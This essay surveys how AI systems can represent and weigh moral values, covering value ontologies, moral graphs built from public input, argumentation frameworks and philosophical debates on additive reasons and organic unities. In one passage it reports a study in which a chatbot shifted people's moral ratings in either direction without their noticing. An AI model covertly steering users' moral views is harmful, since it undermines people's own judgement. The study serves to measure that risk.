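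De Giorgis and colleagues demonstrate the ontology with two visitors looking at a painting of Pietro Micca, an Italian patriot who died blowing up a tunnel that enemy soldiers had entered. One visitor admires his patriotism, while the other thinks self-preservation matters more. The Schwartz module classifies patriotism under both societal security and caring, so the reasoner places it in both conservation and self-transcendence. It classifies self-preservation under self-direction, which belongs to openness to change. The reasoner then infers that patriotism has a social focus and self-preservation a personal one.

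These conclusions follow from the axioms, but the classifications behind them are debatable. Schwartz's definition of security includes the safety of the self, which sounds much like self-preservation. If the designers had classified self-preservation under security, both visitors' values would belong to conservation, and their disagreement would no longer be between opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

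Patriotism causes a subtler problem because it belongs to both conservation and self-transcendence. The axioms allow conservation only a self-protective attitude and self-transcendence only a growth attitude, so patriotism must have an attitude that is both. De Giorgis and colleagues report both attitudes as a result. One attitude is described as proactive and the other as reactive, so it would be natural to add an axiom making them disjoint. The reasoner would then reject the patriotism example as contradictory, which means the result of a consistency check depends on how much the designers have chosen to rule out.

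### From a sentence to a value

ValueNet finds values in text using a large table of triggers, which links word meanings and other entries in language databases to the moral foundations. De Giorgis and colleagues give the example "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship." First, a program called FRED turns the sentence into a graph of its concepts and their relations. A second program then looks up every node and edge in the table. "Protest" triggers subversion and "dictatorship" triggers oppression, so the program adds both labels to the graph.

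Both labels are violations, although most readers would think the speaker is defending liberty. The program looks up each element separately, so the word "against" does not reverse the label for "dictatorship". A sentence about a dictatorship crushing a protest contains the same two triggers. As with Constantin's lion and fence, a list of active concepts leaves out how they are arranged.

In *Uncovering Values*, Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues (2022) tested this method on 6,075 tweets that people had labelled with moral foundations. ValueNet had an F1 score of 0.44, compared with 0.27 for random guessing and 0.45 for the best of several language-model methods that also had no training on the task. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found.

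The overall figure makes ValueNet look better at assigning moral labels than it is, because it gives more weight to common labels and the most common one was "non-moral", on which ValueNet scored 0.65. Its scores for the ten moral labels average only 0.27, compared with 0.10 for random guessing. It scored highest on harm, at 0.50, but only 0.13 on fairness and 0.11 on authority.

The method does make its mistakes easy to trace. One tweet condemned anti-Islamic bigotry and pointed out that ISIS murders more Muslims than anyone else. Annotators chose cheating and harm, and the program added purity. Asprino and colleagues traced this to the entry for "Muslim", because the table links religion to purity. A designer can correct that entry. The language models gave no comparable explanation. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, from the same research group, have since proposed newer language models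 for moral classification.

In *Explainable Moral Values*, Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024) tested the frames. They had a small language model write sentences after seeing examples of one of ten values or violations, then calculated how well each of the 6,844 sentences satisfied each frame. The intended frame was the best fit for only 30% of the sentences. The frames have 51 roles on average and share many of them, such as "agent" and "time", so a sentence can satisfy incompatible values almost equally well. For example, rescuing a child and hitting one both involve an agent acting on another person.

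The frames still contain useful information. A classifier that used only the degrees of satisfaction identified the intended value 50% of the time, while word frequencies alone reached at most 49%. Using both reached 62%. However, nobody checked whether the sentences expressed the intended values, and the name "John" was among the best predictors for several values. Some of the accuracy probably comes from word patterns typical of the model that generated the sentences.

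### A doctor's prescription in ApplE

ValueNet can label an act with both a value and a violation without determining whether the act is right. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) presents an ontology that also determines whether an act is right. One part covers ethical theories and principles, and the other covers an event's context, including who acted, with what intention, whom the action affected and what resulted.

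Their main example is a doctor who, meaning well, prescribes a teenager thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin after dental surgery. The large dose is against policy, and the patient becomes addicted. The ontology records one upheld principle (beneficence), two violated ones (responsibility and nonmaleficence) and two consequences (pain relief and addiction). A rule then calculates

score = severity × utility × duration + intention + violated principle + upheld principle

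and classifies the action as morally wrong if the score is below zero. Severity, utility and duration all describe a consequence. With illustrative numbers, the addiction might contribute 3 × (−1) × 3 = −9. Adding 1 for the good intention, −1 for a violated principle and 1 for the upheld one gives −8, so the prescription is wrong.

This agrees with the verdict Aijaz and colleagues wanted, but the rule does not weigh the addiction against the pain relief. They wrote it in SWRL, a rule language that extends OWL. A SWRL rule applies whenever any combination of stored facts meets its conditions, so one sufficiently bad consequence is enough for an action to be classified as wrong. Suppose an operation saves a patient's life but causes severe pain for a few days. The pain might contribute 3 × (−1) × 1 = −3, which gives a total of −2 with the same intention and principles. The rule classifies the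 operation as wrong without including the saved life in that total.

The published rule also does not require the agent with the intention to be the one who performed the action. This makes no difference in a database with one doctor, but in a larger database the rule could combine a surgeon's operation with a burglar's intention.

Aijaz and colleagues call the verdicts indicative and acknowledge that their separate rule for morally grey actions is too rigid, because it requires good and bad factors to balance exactly. They suggest adding a learning model for hard cases. Their ontology passed an automatic scan for common design errors, a consistency check and a series of test questions. None of these tests was designed to assess whether the scoring rule gives good moral advice.

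### Rival theories in one ontology

Researchers who build value-aware systems use words such as "norm" and "alignment" in incompatible ways. *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, gives them a common vocabulary of agents, norms, values, outcomes and statements. The ontology can represent an agent's statement that a norm promotes fairness without implying that the statement is true.

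The ontology was used to encode three existing proposals, and all three fitted without logical inconsistency. In the first, a norm is good if it leads to states that satisfy the chosen values. In the second, norms support or oppose values directly, whatever results the norms have. The third is Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, which is neutral between these two views.

This is useful for comparing proposals, but it also shows why consistency is weak evidence for a theory of value. The first two proposals can differ on which norms to adopt, and the reasoner finds both consistent. Even a morally absurd theory can be consistent. If someone swapped the names "care" and "harm" throughout ValueNet's moral foundations module, each pair would still have one value and one violation, and a reasoner would find no new contradiction. To discover the error, a person would have to look at cases and judge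 that hurting people is not a value.

OWL also cannot express some of the mathematics in these proposals. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could not always use it to calculate sums and averages, including the alignment score of a value taxonomy. They also could not define idempotence and monotonicity, two of the conditions that keep a taxonomy's weights coherent. A designer who wants a weighted judgement from such an ontology has to compute it with a separate program.

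## Ranking values by situation

A program can store comparisons between values, such as "when breaking bad news, honesty comes before kindness", instead of computing a weighted sum. A comparison does not require a common scale for honesty and kindness, and it can hold in one situation but not in others.

### Value cards

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected comparisons of this sort from the public. They consider single words like "honesty" too vague to guide a chatbot, so they record each value on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by that value. "Honesty" then becomes several cards, including "Epistemic Humility", for people who attend to doubts about their own claims, and "Embodied Authenticity", for people who attend to whether their words match their inner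 sense of truth.

The cards leave out anything that is only a means to an end. A person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion belongs on a card, because intimacy is part of what she cares about in the friendship.

A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed the participants. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: one about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one about a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and one about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked for a personal story or a role model, and then asked what the person in the story had paid attention to. 97% of participants arrived at a card. A program merged nearly identical cards, and 95% of participants said the merged card represented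 them well.

### How judgements become edges

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. This can happen because the first clarifies what mattered about the second, or because it balances the second against other concerns. A value can be more important than another without being wiser, since someone who puts honesty before kindness still needs kindness.

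To collect these judgements, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, a narrator who used to value discipline realises that its point was a sense of achievement, and concludes that curiosity is a more effective way to get it. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. If a majority answered "yes", the researchers drew an edge from the first value to the second in a moral graph and labelled the edge with the context.

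To find the winning value in each context, they used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. In its standard version, and ignoring a constant factor, the score of a value v is

score(v) = 1 + 0.85 × Σ score(u) / k(u)

The sum covers every value u with an edge to v, and k(u) is the number of edges that leave u. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then B scores 1, A scores 1.85 and D scores 2.57. A and D each have one incoming edge, but D scores higher because its edge comes from A, which has a higher score than B.

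PageRank turns the comparisons back into numbers, and it can rank a value above others that participants judged wiser. Suppose five values each have a single edge to "patience", and "patience" has edges to two wiser values. Patience scores 1 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.25, while the two wiser values score only 1 + 0.85 × 5.25/2 = 3.23 each. A designer could avoid selecting patience by choosing only among values that have no wiser alternative in the graph.

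The winning values can then serve as a training target. At each point in a conversation, a language model would identify the context and look up the winning card. Human annotators or another model would rate possible replies by how well they fit the card, and developers would train the chatbot on those ratings. Klingefjord and colleagues left this step to later work. On the grant page *Wise AI*, Klingefjord announced a plan to train an open-source model this way within four to six months, but the final report there gives no results. The published evidence therefore concerns the graph, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on it.

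### What 500 Americans produced

The study had 500 participants, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes each and together produced a graph with 85 values and 100 edges. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. The moral graph scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

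An appendix describes the 89% as people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That claim is stronger than the question supports, since a voter can consider an election fair and still prefer the losing candidate.

The researchers also looked for signs that the graph ranks values higher when people with relevant experience hold them. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, at 22%. As votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value that about 13 of these people expressed.

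People's rankings rarely conflicted. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, counted 71 possible edges with enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. The final graph contained one small cycle.

Two features of the method made agreement likely. GPT-4 selected the pairs based on whether one value could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. The graph is also sparse, with 100 edges covering less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values, so there are few places where a cycle could occur.

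### Learning or persuasion

An edge from discipline to curiosity might mean that people recognised a real improvement, that GPT-4 wrote a good story, or that one card was more pleasant to read. The discipline card mentions "strategies for instilling discipline", while the curiosity card mentions moments when someone's eyes light up with interest.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom and do not report showing anyone the same transition in reverse. They acknowledge that the stories may carry the model's biases and suggest using real stories from participants' chats instead. The Meaning Alignment Institute also recognises that a superintelligent AI extending the graph must not be able to write convincing moral reasoning for arbitrary transitions. The same condition applies to GPT-4's stories, but the researchers did not test whether GPT-4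 met it.

There is evidence that AI can argue people into moral views in either direction. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. If a rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, and if it was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it. The average ratings changed as follows:

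| Condition | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they did not notice its influence.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The neutral condition is a weak check for this drift, because its ratings started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled drift out as the explanation. Their participants also had a conversation, while those in the moral graph study only read short stories. The experiment still shows that people can sincerely and lastingly accept an AI's moral reasoning without having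 learned anything, since the same chatbot moved people both ways, but it does not show that GPT-4's stories misled anyone.

Persuasion and learning can also occur together, as when a teacher gives a good argument. It would be fairer to write each story in both directions and show each version to a different group. If most people accept the move from discipline to curiosity and reject the reverse, the edge reflects something about the two values, but if majorities accept both, it reflects the storytelling. Researchers could test the wording of the cards in the same way.

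### A grammar for values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which presents the moral graph as an example of a "thick model of value". A thick model specifies what form a value must have and how values relate to each other, which preference rankings and written principles do not. Suppose a chatbot is told to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing, and explaining the concepts could all count as helpful, and the instruction does not specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity.

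The paper compares a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say with them. It also compares it to a type system, the part of a programming language that rejects meaningless operations such as dividing a name by a date. A thick model can constrain values in several ways:

- By format: a value must be a criterion that is part of living well, as on the cards.
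- By practice: a rule counts as a norm only if, for example, a community accepts it.
- By fitness: a consideration must remain beneficial from many people's standpoints.
- By improvement: a new value must correct or complete an older one.

One objection is that choosing the grammar already takes a moral stance. English grammar allows both "abortion is murder" and "abortion is not murder", but the card format excludes such statements as ideology, in favor of a personal value behind them. But a believer may think God's command is all that matters here.

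One participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder, a claim about what is right for everyone. The chatbot eventually turned this into a value about personal faith, with a card called "Religious Adherence" about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She replied that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers, and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the published transcript contains no revised card.

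The other constraints also favour some values over others. Testing whether a value is beneficial from many standpoints favours impartial values over loyalty to one's own family, and preferring values that balance several concerns works against absolute prohibitions.

*Full-Stack Alignment* replies that a thick model fixes the structure of values without choosing their content or committing anyone to a theory such as utilitarianism. It also points out that preference surveys are no more neutral, because researchers need some idea of what values are to decide which comparisons to ask about. This second reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that a format can be neutral. It is a reason to be open about the stance a format takes. The moral graph study offers some reassurance, as participants whose first answers sounded ideological felt as well represented as the others.

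### Priorities that depend on context

The edges of a moral graph record what people consider wiser. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, propose a similar graph for what a language model actually puts first. Its nodes are values and instructions, and there is a separate set of edges for each context C:

G_C = (V, E_C)

An edge runs from A₁ to A₂ if

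M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C)

Here D is the model's decision when A₁ and A₂ compete in context C, and M measures how strongly that decision favours each one. Tang and colleagues do not specify how to calculate M, but it could be based on the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. They report no experiments, so the graph is a way of describing models rather than a finding about them.

Values can be ranked according to context, which includes the user, the earlier conversation, the time, and information from outside tools. A fixed order would not suit every user, because creativity may come before factual accuracy for a novelist, while a researcher needs the reverse.

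Tang and colleagues also distinguish conflicts that more information could settle from those it could not. If a model's training data names one British prime minister and a news source names another, checking further sources will help. If a city can afford either to modernise its hospital or to restore a polluted river, people may know all the facts and still disagree. Tang and colleagues think some dilemmas of this second kind have no correct answer. They consider whether a model should then refuse, present several perspectives, or let users set the priorities, but do not choose among them.

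### When rankings run in a circle

A priority graph can contain cycles. Suppose that in one context honesty outranks kindness, kindness outranks loyalty, and loyalty outranks honesty. If weights w represented this ranking, then

w(honesty) > w(kindness) > w(loyalty) > w(honesty)

No set of numerical weights can reproduce a ranking in which honesty is part of a cycle, because honesty's weight would have to be greater than itself. The formula for priority graphs allows such cycles because the decision D can change depending on which two values conflict. If M gave honesty the same score against every other value, a cycle would be impossible.

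If a machine's ranking of values forms a cycle, no value ranks highest, and its choice depends on the order of comparison. Suppose it ranks honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty, and loyalty above honesty. It will choose loyalty if it compares honesty with kindness first and then compares the winner with loyalty, but it will choose honesty if it starts with kindness and loyalty.

If a finite graph of ranked values has no cycles, the values can always be given numbers that match the ranking, just as a person's consistent preferences can. The graph does not determine how large the gaps between those numbers are.

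An apparent cycle may also come from mixing contexts. Perhaps honesty outranks kindness when a doctor gives a diagnosis, kindness outranks loyalty when a friend bullies a newcomer, and loyalty outranks honesty when a stranger asks about a friend's secret. Weights that vary by context can represent all three judgements (the numbers are illustrative):

| Context | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
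| Giving a diagnosis | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A friend bullies a newcomer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A stranger asks about a friend's secret | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Averaging the rows gives every value a weight of 2 and erases all three judgements. Pooling data across contexts can even reverse a judgement that holds in every context. Suppose people approve of frank replies more often than tactful ones both in emergencies (90% against 80%) and in everyday matters (30% against 20%). If 10 of 100 frank replies and 90 of 100 tactful ones come from emergencies, the overall approval rates are 36% for frankness and 74% for tact. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In a related result, *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for combining moral preferences without regard to context violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members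 do.

A weakness of context-dependent weights is that a designer can remove any cycle by declaring that its comparisons belong to different contexts. If every judgement gets its own context, the weights fit perfectly but predict nothing about new cases. Contexts therefore need to be general enough to apply to new cases, and designers should define them before looking for cycles.

The same table shows how a group's ranking can form a cycle even when no member's does. If the three rows are three people's weights in a single context, two people put honesty above kindness, two put kindness above loyalty, and two put loyalty above honesty. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. The moral graph can contain such cycles because majorities determine its edges. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles to reveal conflicts over power that one side must lose, and suggest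 separate models or a vote in such cases. But a cycle could equally be a by-product of counting majorities, and another majority vote on each pair would only repeat it. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of the one cycle they found in their study.

### Arguments and their audiences

An older scheme uses a ranking of values to decide which arguments to accept. It builds on Phan Minh Dung's representation of a debate as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as edges. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, objected that in moral and legal debates an argument can attack another without defeating it. For example, one person may want higher income tax for the sake of equality, while another opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still keep their own view, because they rank the two values differently.

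Bench-Capon therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes and adds a ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and the ranking does not place B's value above A's. This means an attack also succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if their values are not ranked against each other. Later papers call a ranking an "audience". *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) requires an audience to rank all the values, while *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) allows some pairs to be left unranked.

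The ranking of values must not be circular, although arguments may attack each other in a circle. If no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value, a complete ranking gives exactly one set of acceptable arguments. A program finds this set by accepting every undefeated argument, removing the arguments these defeat, and repeating with those that remain.

Bench-Capon applies this to a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Close to a coma, he enters Carla's house while she is out and uses some of hers. The debate starts with four arguments:

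| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may use another's property to save his life | Life | D |
| B: Whoever infringes property rights must compensate the owner | Property | A |
| C: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | B |
| D: Poverty is no defence for theft | Property | C |

If the audience ranks life above property, B's attack on A and D's attack on C fail. A and C are then acceptable and defeat D and B, so Hal may take the insulin even if he can never pay for it. If the audience ranks property above life, the attacks by A and C fail instead. B and D are then acceptable, so Hal owes compensation however poor he is.

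But Carla is diabetic too, which adds two arguments about life. Argument E is that Hal endangers Carla's life. E attacks A, and B attacks E because replacing the insulin would remove the danger. Argument F is that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's. F attacks C, and A attacks F.

With life ranked first, B's attack on E fails, so E is acceptable and defeats A. Nothing else attacks D or F, so both are acceptable. F defeats C, the only argument against B, so B is acceptable too. With property ranked first, C's attack on B fails. B then defeats A and E, D and F remain acceptable, and F defeats C. Under both rankings, Hal must compensate for what he took. Bench-Capon calls an argument like B objectively acceptable, meaning that people can agree on it even if they disagree about which value matters more.

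This agreement depends on which arguments are in the graph. If E is missing, for instance because Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, the two audiences disagree again. The situation can therefore change the verdict by changing which arguments are available, even if the ranking of values stays fixed. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*. They consider it unclear whether the ranking should stay fixed, and recommend research on how preferences should adapt to different states.

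The computation needed to test every audience grows quickly with the number of values. Three values have 6 complete rankings, and the ten values on the Schwartz circle have 3,628,800. Morgan and Wyner report that deciding whether an argument is acceptable to at least one audience is NP-hard, even under tight restrictions on the graph, so no known method is fast in every case. A robot that already has its ranking avoids this problem because it evaluates only one audience.

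A more basic limitation is that the ranking doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the care robot considers forcing the patient to take her pill for the sake of her health, and the only counterargument is that force violates her autonomy. If the robot's audience ranks health above autonomy, the counterargument fails, whether the pill would save her life or relieve a mild headache. To represent that difference, a designer could split "health" into several values of different rank or give the arguments numerical strengths.

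## Combining weighted values into a verdict

Numerical strengths let a program treat a life-saving pill differently from a headache pill, but the program then needs a rule for combining the numbers. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), which describes a layered graph of moral arguments, calls addition the most intuitive rule, though a controversial one. In that framework, the rule is a premise inside each argument, so designers can replace it without rebuilding the graph.

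### What addition assumes

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives an exact version of the additive model. A situation is a list of factors. Each factor x is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and each has a weight w. An act is permissible if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0

In one of Keeling's examples, the factors in going to the dentist are having a toothache and having to pay. With illustrative weights of 3 for the toothache and −1 for the payment, a paid visit with a toothache scores 3 − 1 = 2. An absent factor counts with its sign reversed, so a free visit without a toothache scores −3 + 1 = −2.

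The sum makes sense only if pain and money share a scale. The weights also have to be fixed, so that a toothache counts for 3 on every occasion. And the factors must not interact, which means that the toothache's contribution cannot depend on whether the visit is free. (If a weight changes with circumstances, a designer can list those circumstances as further factors, and the change becomes an interaction.)

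Keeling grants that the model explains why competing considerations seem to pull us in different directions. The model also supports a popular method in moral philosophy of testing whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method in 1975 when he described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns the boy, while the other finds the boy already drowning and does nothing. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

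Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that arguments like this rely on an unstated assumption that factors are added together. In a sum, a factor that makes no difference in one case has a weight of zero, so it makes no difference in any case. If factors interact, a factor that makes no difference in one case may still decide another. For example, if a patient has asked her robot to wake her for her medicine, waking her may be no worse than letting her sleep. It does not follow that waking people is harmless when they have not asked for it.

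### Pleasure in a cruel scene

Two comparisons are enough to show that the factors of a moral judgement can interact. Imagine someone watching children play. The scene is better if the onlooker enjoys it. Now imagine someone watching a man being beaten. This scene is worse if the onlooker enjoys it:

V(play, enjoyed) > V(play, not enjoyed)

V(beating, enjoyed) < V(beating, not enjoyed)

If V is a sum with one fixed weight for pleasure, that weight must be positive to satisfy the first line and negative to satisfy the second, which is impossible. The proof uses only which scene is better, not how much better, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not remove the contradiction.

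A hedonist can avoid this problem by rejecting the second comparison. On that view, the beating is terrible either way, and the onlooker's pleasure is a small good in a bad situation. Our revulsion would then reflect the harm that people who enjoy cruelty tend to cause. This position is consistent, but anyone who thinks the enjoyment is bad in itself needs something other than a fixed weight for pleasure.

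In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore calls a whole organic if its intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His example is consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is conscious of it, and consciousness of a dull object often has little value, yet being conscious of something beautiful is very good. Moore insisted that belonging to a whole does not change a part's own value, so a part with no value of its own still has none when the whole is very good.

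### Two places to put the difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) expresses Moore's view as a formula. If two parts have the values a and b, and their combination has a further value c "as a whole", the total is

a + b + c

Thomas Hurka calls this the holistic reading of organic unities and contrasts it with a variability reading, on which there is no separate c and the parts themselves change value when they combine. With illustrative numbers for the beating:

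| | Holistic reading | Variability reading |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's pain | −10 | −10 |
| The onlooker's pleasure | +2 | −3 |
| The combination | −5 | – |
| Total | −13 | −13 |

Without the pleasure, the scene is worth −10 on both readings. The totals can always be made to match, because the variability reading can add to the value of one part whatever the holistic reading assigns to the combination.

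Moore thought it good that a vicious person suffers punishment, and the two readings imply different ways to feel about it. On the holistic reading, the pain is still bad, so the right response mixes satisfaction at justice with sorrow at the suffering. On the variability reading, the pain has become good, so the right response would be simple joy, which the encyclopedia calls implausible. The case of the sadistic onlooker seems to favour the variability reading, since few people would want to say that his pleasure is good as far as it goes.

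Jonathan Dancy defends variable values. He is known for holism about reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason for an act in one situation and a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), he extends this view to intrinsic value, arguing that values and reasons are so closely linked that if one varies with context, the other must too. Campbell Brown, in *Two kinds of holism about values*, sides with Moore, partly because variable values require more evaluations than necessary. Fletcher, in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, replies that Moore's view does not really have this advantage.

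A programmer would implement Moore's view by adding a node for the combination, with its own number. Dancy's view requires each weight to be a function of the other nodes. The two could produce identical verdicts, but a machine that explained itself would describe the onlooker's pleasure as good but outweighed under Moore's view, and as bad under Dancy's.

### Adding a concept for the combination

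Defenders of addition can accept both comparisons and argue that the list of concepts is incomplete. Pleasure keeps its weight of +2, and the designer adds a new concept, "pleasure taken in another's pain", with a weight of −5. The beating then scores −10 + 2 − 5 = −13 by ordinary addition. The new concept has to be a relation between the pleasure and the pain. If it were active whenever both were present, it would count against a woman who is delighted by a letter and doesn't know that her neighbour is ill.

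The same approach works in many other cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes cycling and music but dislikes them together. If the reason is that music drowns out the traffic, a designer can add "safety" to the list of values and still sum them. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* questions Moore's principle itself, using Schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune, as its main test case.

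Sometimes the designer does not even need a longer list. On a view often attributed to Kant, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. No fixed weights for virtue and happiness can reproduce this, but if the designer replaces "happy" with "gets what she deserves", weights of 4 and 2 fit perfectly:

| Person | Value | Virtuous (4) | Gets what she deserves (2) |
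|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | Yes | No |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | No | Yes |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | No | No |

Whether value is additive depends partly on which concepts are included in the sum. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. But if a designer may add a concept for every combination, a sum can reproduce any set of verdicts, including absurd ones, so the claim that values add up no longer rules anything out. The moral theory then lies in the choice of concepts. For example, a designer who lists "pleasure taken in another's pain" with a negative weight has already decided that sadistic pleasure is bad.

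In practice, most combinations of features probably need no special treatment. Thirty features have only 435 pairs, and a designer might find that a dozen of them matter. The additive model is testable if the designer fixes a short list of such pairs in advance and then tries the model on new cases.

### When one reason is enough

Keeling's own objection concerns how reasons combine when they all point the same way. He begins with a bomb that goes off if exactly one of two switches is flipped. Two villains, unknown to each other, are each trying to reach a switch. We should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. If one succeeds and the other fails, the sum is w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁, and both must reach the threshold for panic:

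w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 and w₂ − w₁ ≥ 0

This forces w₁ to equal w₂. If both villains succeed, w₁ + w₂ must be negative, and if both fail, −w₁ − w₂ must be negative. These last two requirements contradict each other, so no suitable weights exist.

Keeling concedes that this is not decisive, because the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and the villains' movements matter only as causes of the explosion. He therefore turns to more ordinary cases. Suppose you promised your grandmother to give money to homeless people when you could afford it, and you meet someone in need. The promise and kindness are each reason enough to give. Suppose instead that a court asks you to confirm that you saw the defendant plotting against the state. You should confirm it only if that would be both honest (you did see it) and just (the state is legitimate).

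In each case, when one factor is present and the other absent, the sum is again either w₁ − w₂ or its opposite, w₂ − w₁. Giving money in the grandmother case requires both sums to pass the threshold, and testifying in the court case requires both to fail. If passing means scoring above zero, the model can handle the court case but not the grandmother case, because two opposite numbers can't both be above zero. If passing means scoring at least zero, it can handle the grandmother case but not the court case, because they can't both be below zero.

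Counting an absent factor as 0 instead of −1 does not solve the problem. If neither reason alone can raise the sum above zero, the two together cannot either, so the court case still fails. Adding a constant does work arithmetically. If absent factors count as −1 and both weights are 1, a constant of +1 makes either reason sufficient, while a constant of −1 makes both necessary. Keeling argues that this repair fails, along with three others. A programmer may be less troubled by the constant, but somebody has to justify it, because it belongs to none of the listed reasons. In the court case, an obvious justification is that testimony that may send someone to prison arguably needs strong support from the start. That would itself count as a reason, giving Keeling's example three reasons instead of two.

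### Values without a common scale

All of these repairs keep a single scale. Some philosophers think certain values cannot be measured on the same scale, and each version of this view requires a different kind of data.

Lexical priority represents each option as a list of scores, ordered from the most important value to the least. A program compares options on the first score and uses the next only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If health comes first, the care robot forces the patient to take the pill, and if autonomy comes first, it stays silent. When scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, ordinary weights can imitate this. For example, weights of 11 on health and 1 on autonomy let one point of health outweigh any difference in autonomy. When scores can take any value on a continuous scale, no finite weight is large enough, since some gains in health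 will always be too small to outweigh a given difference in autonomy. Exact ties also become so rare that the lower value almost never affects the verdict.

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. A program can score each value separately and compare options using the Pareto test that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proposed for clinical protocols. This test leaves two options unranked whenever choosing between them means trading one value for another. A less drastic response, which Keeling attributes to John Broome, is that reasons have weights, but these weights are less precise than numbers.

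Ruth Chang thinks that many hard choices involve neither a lack of comparison nor a tie. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, gives the example of choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. She argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, sets out her small-improvement argument with two artists:

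1. Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo in creative genius.
2. Mozart+, a slightly improved Mozart, is better than Mozart.
3. Mozart+ is not better than Michelangelo.
4. So Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally good either, because anything better than Mozart would then be better than Michelangelo.

The two artists might still be incomparable. To rule this out, Chang imagines a very bad composer, Talentlessi, who is clearly worse than Michelangelo. Chang argues that if Talentlessi improved by tiny steps until he was as good as Mozart, no single step could make him incomparable with Michelangelo, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. This argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and it may be no more reliable. Andersson (2016) argues in *Parity and Comparability* that it begs the question.

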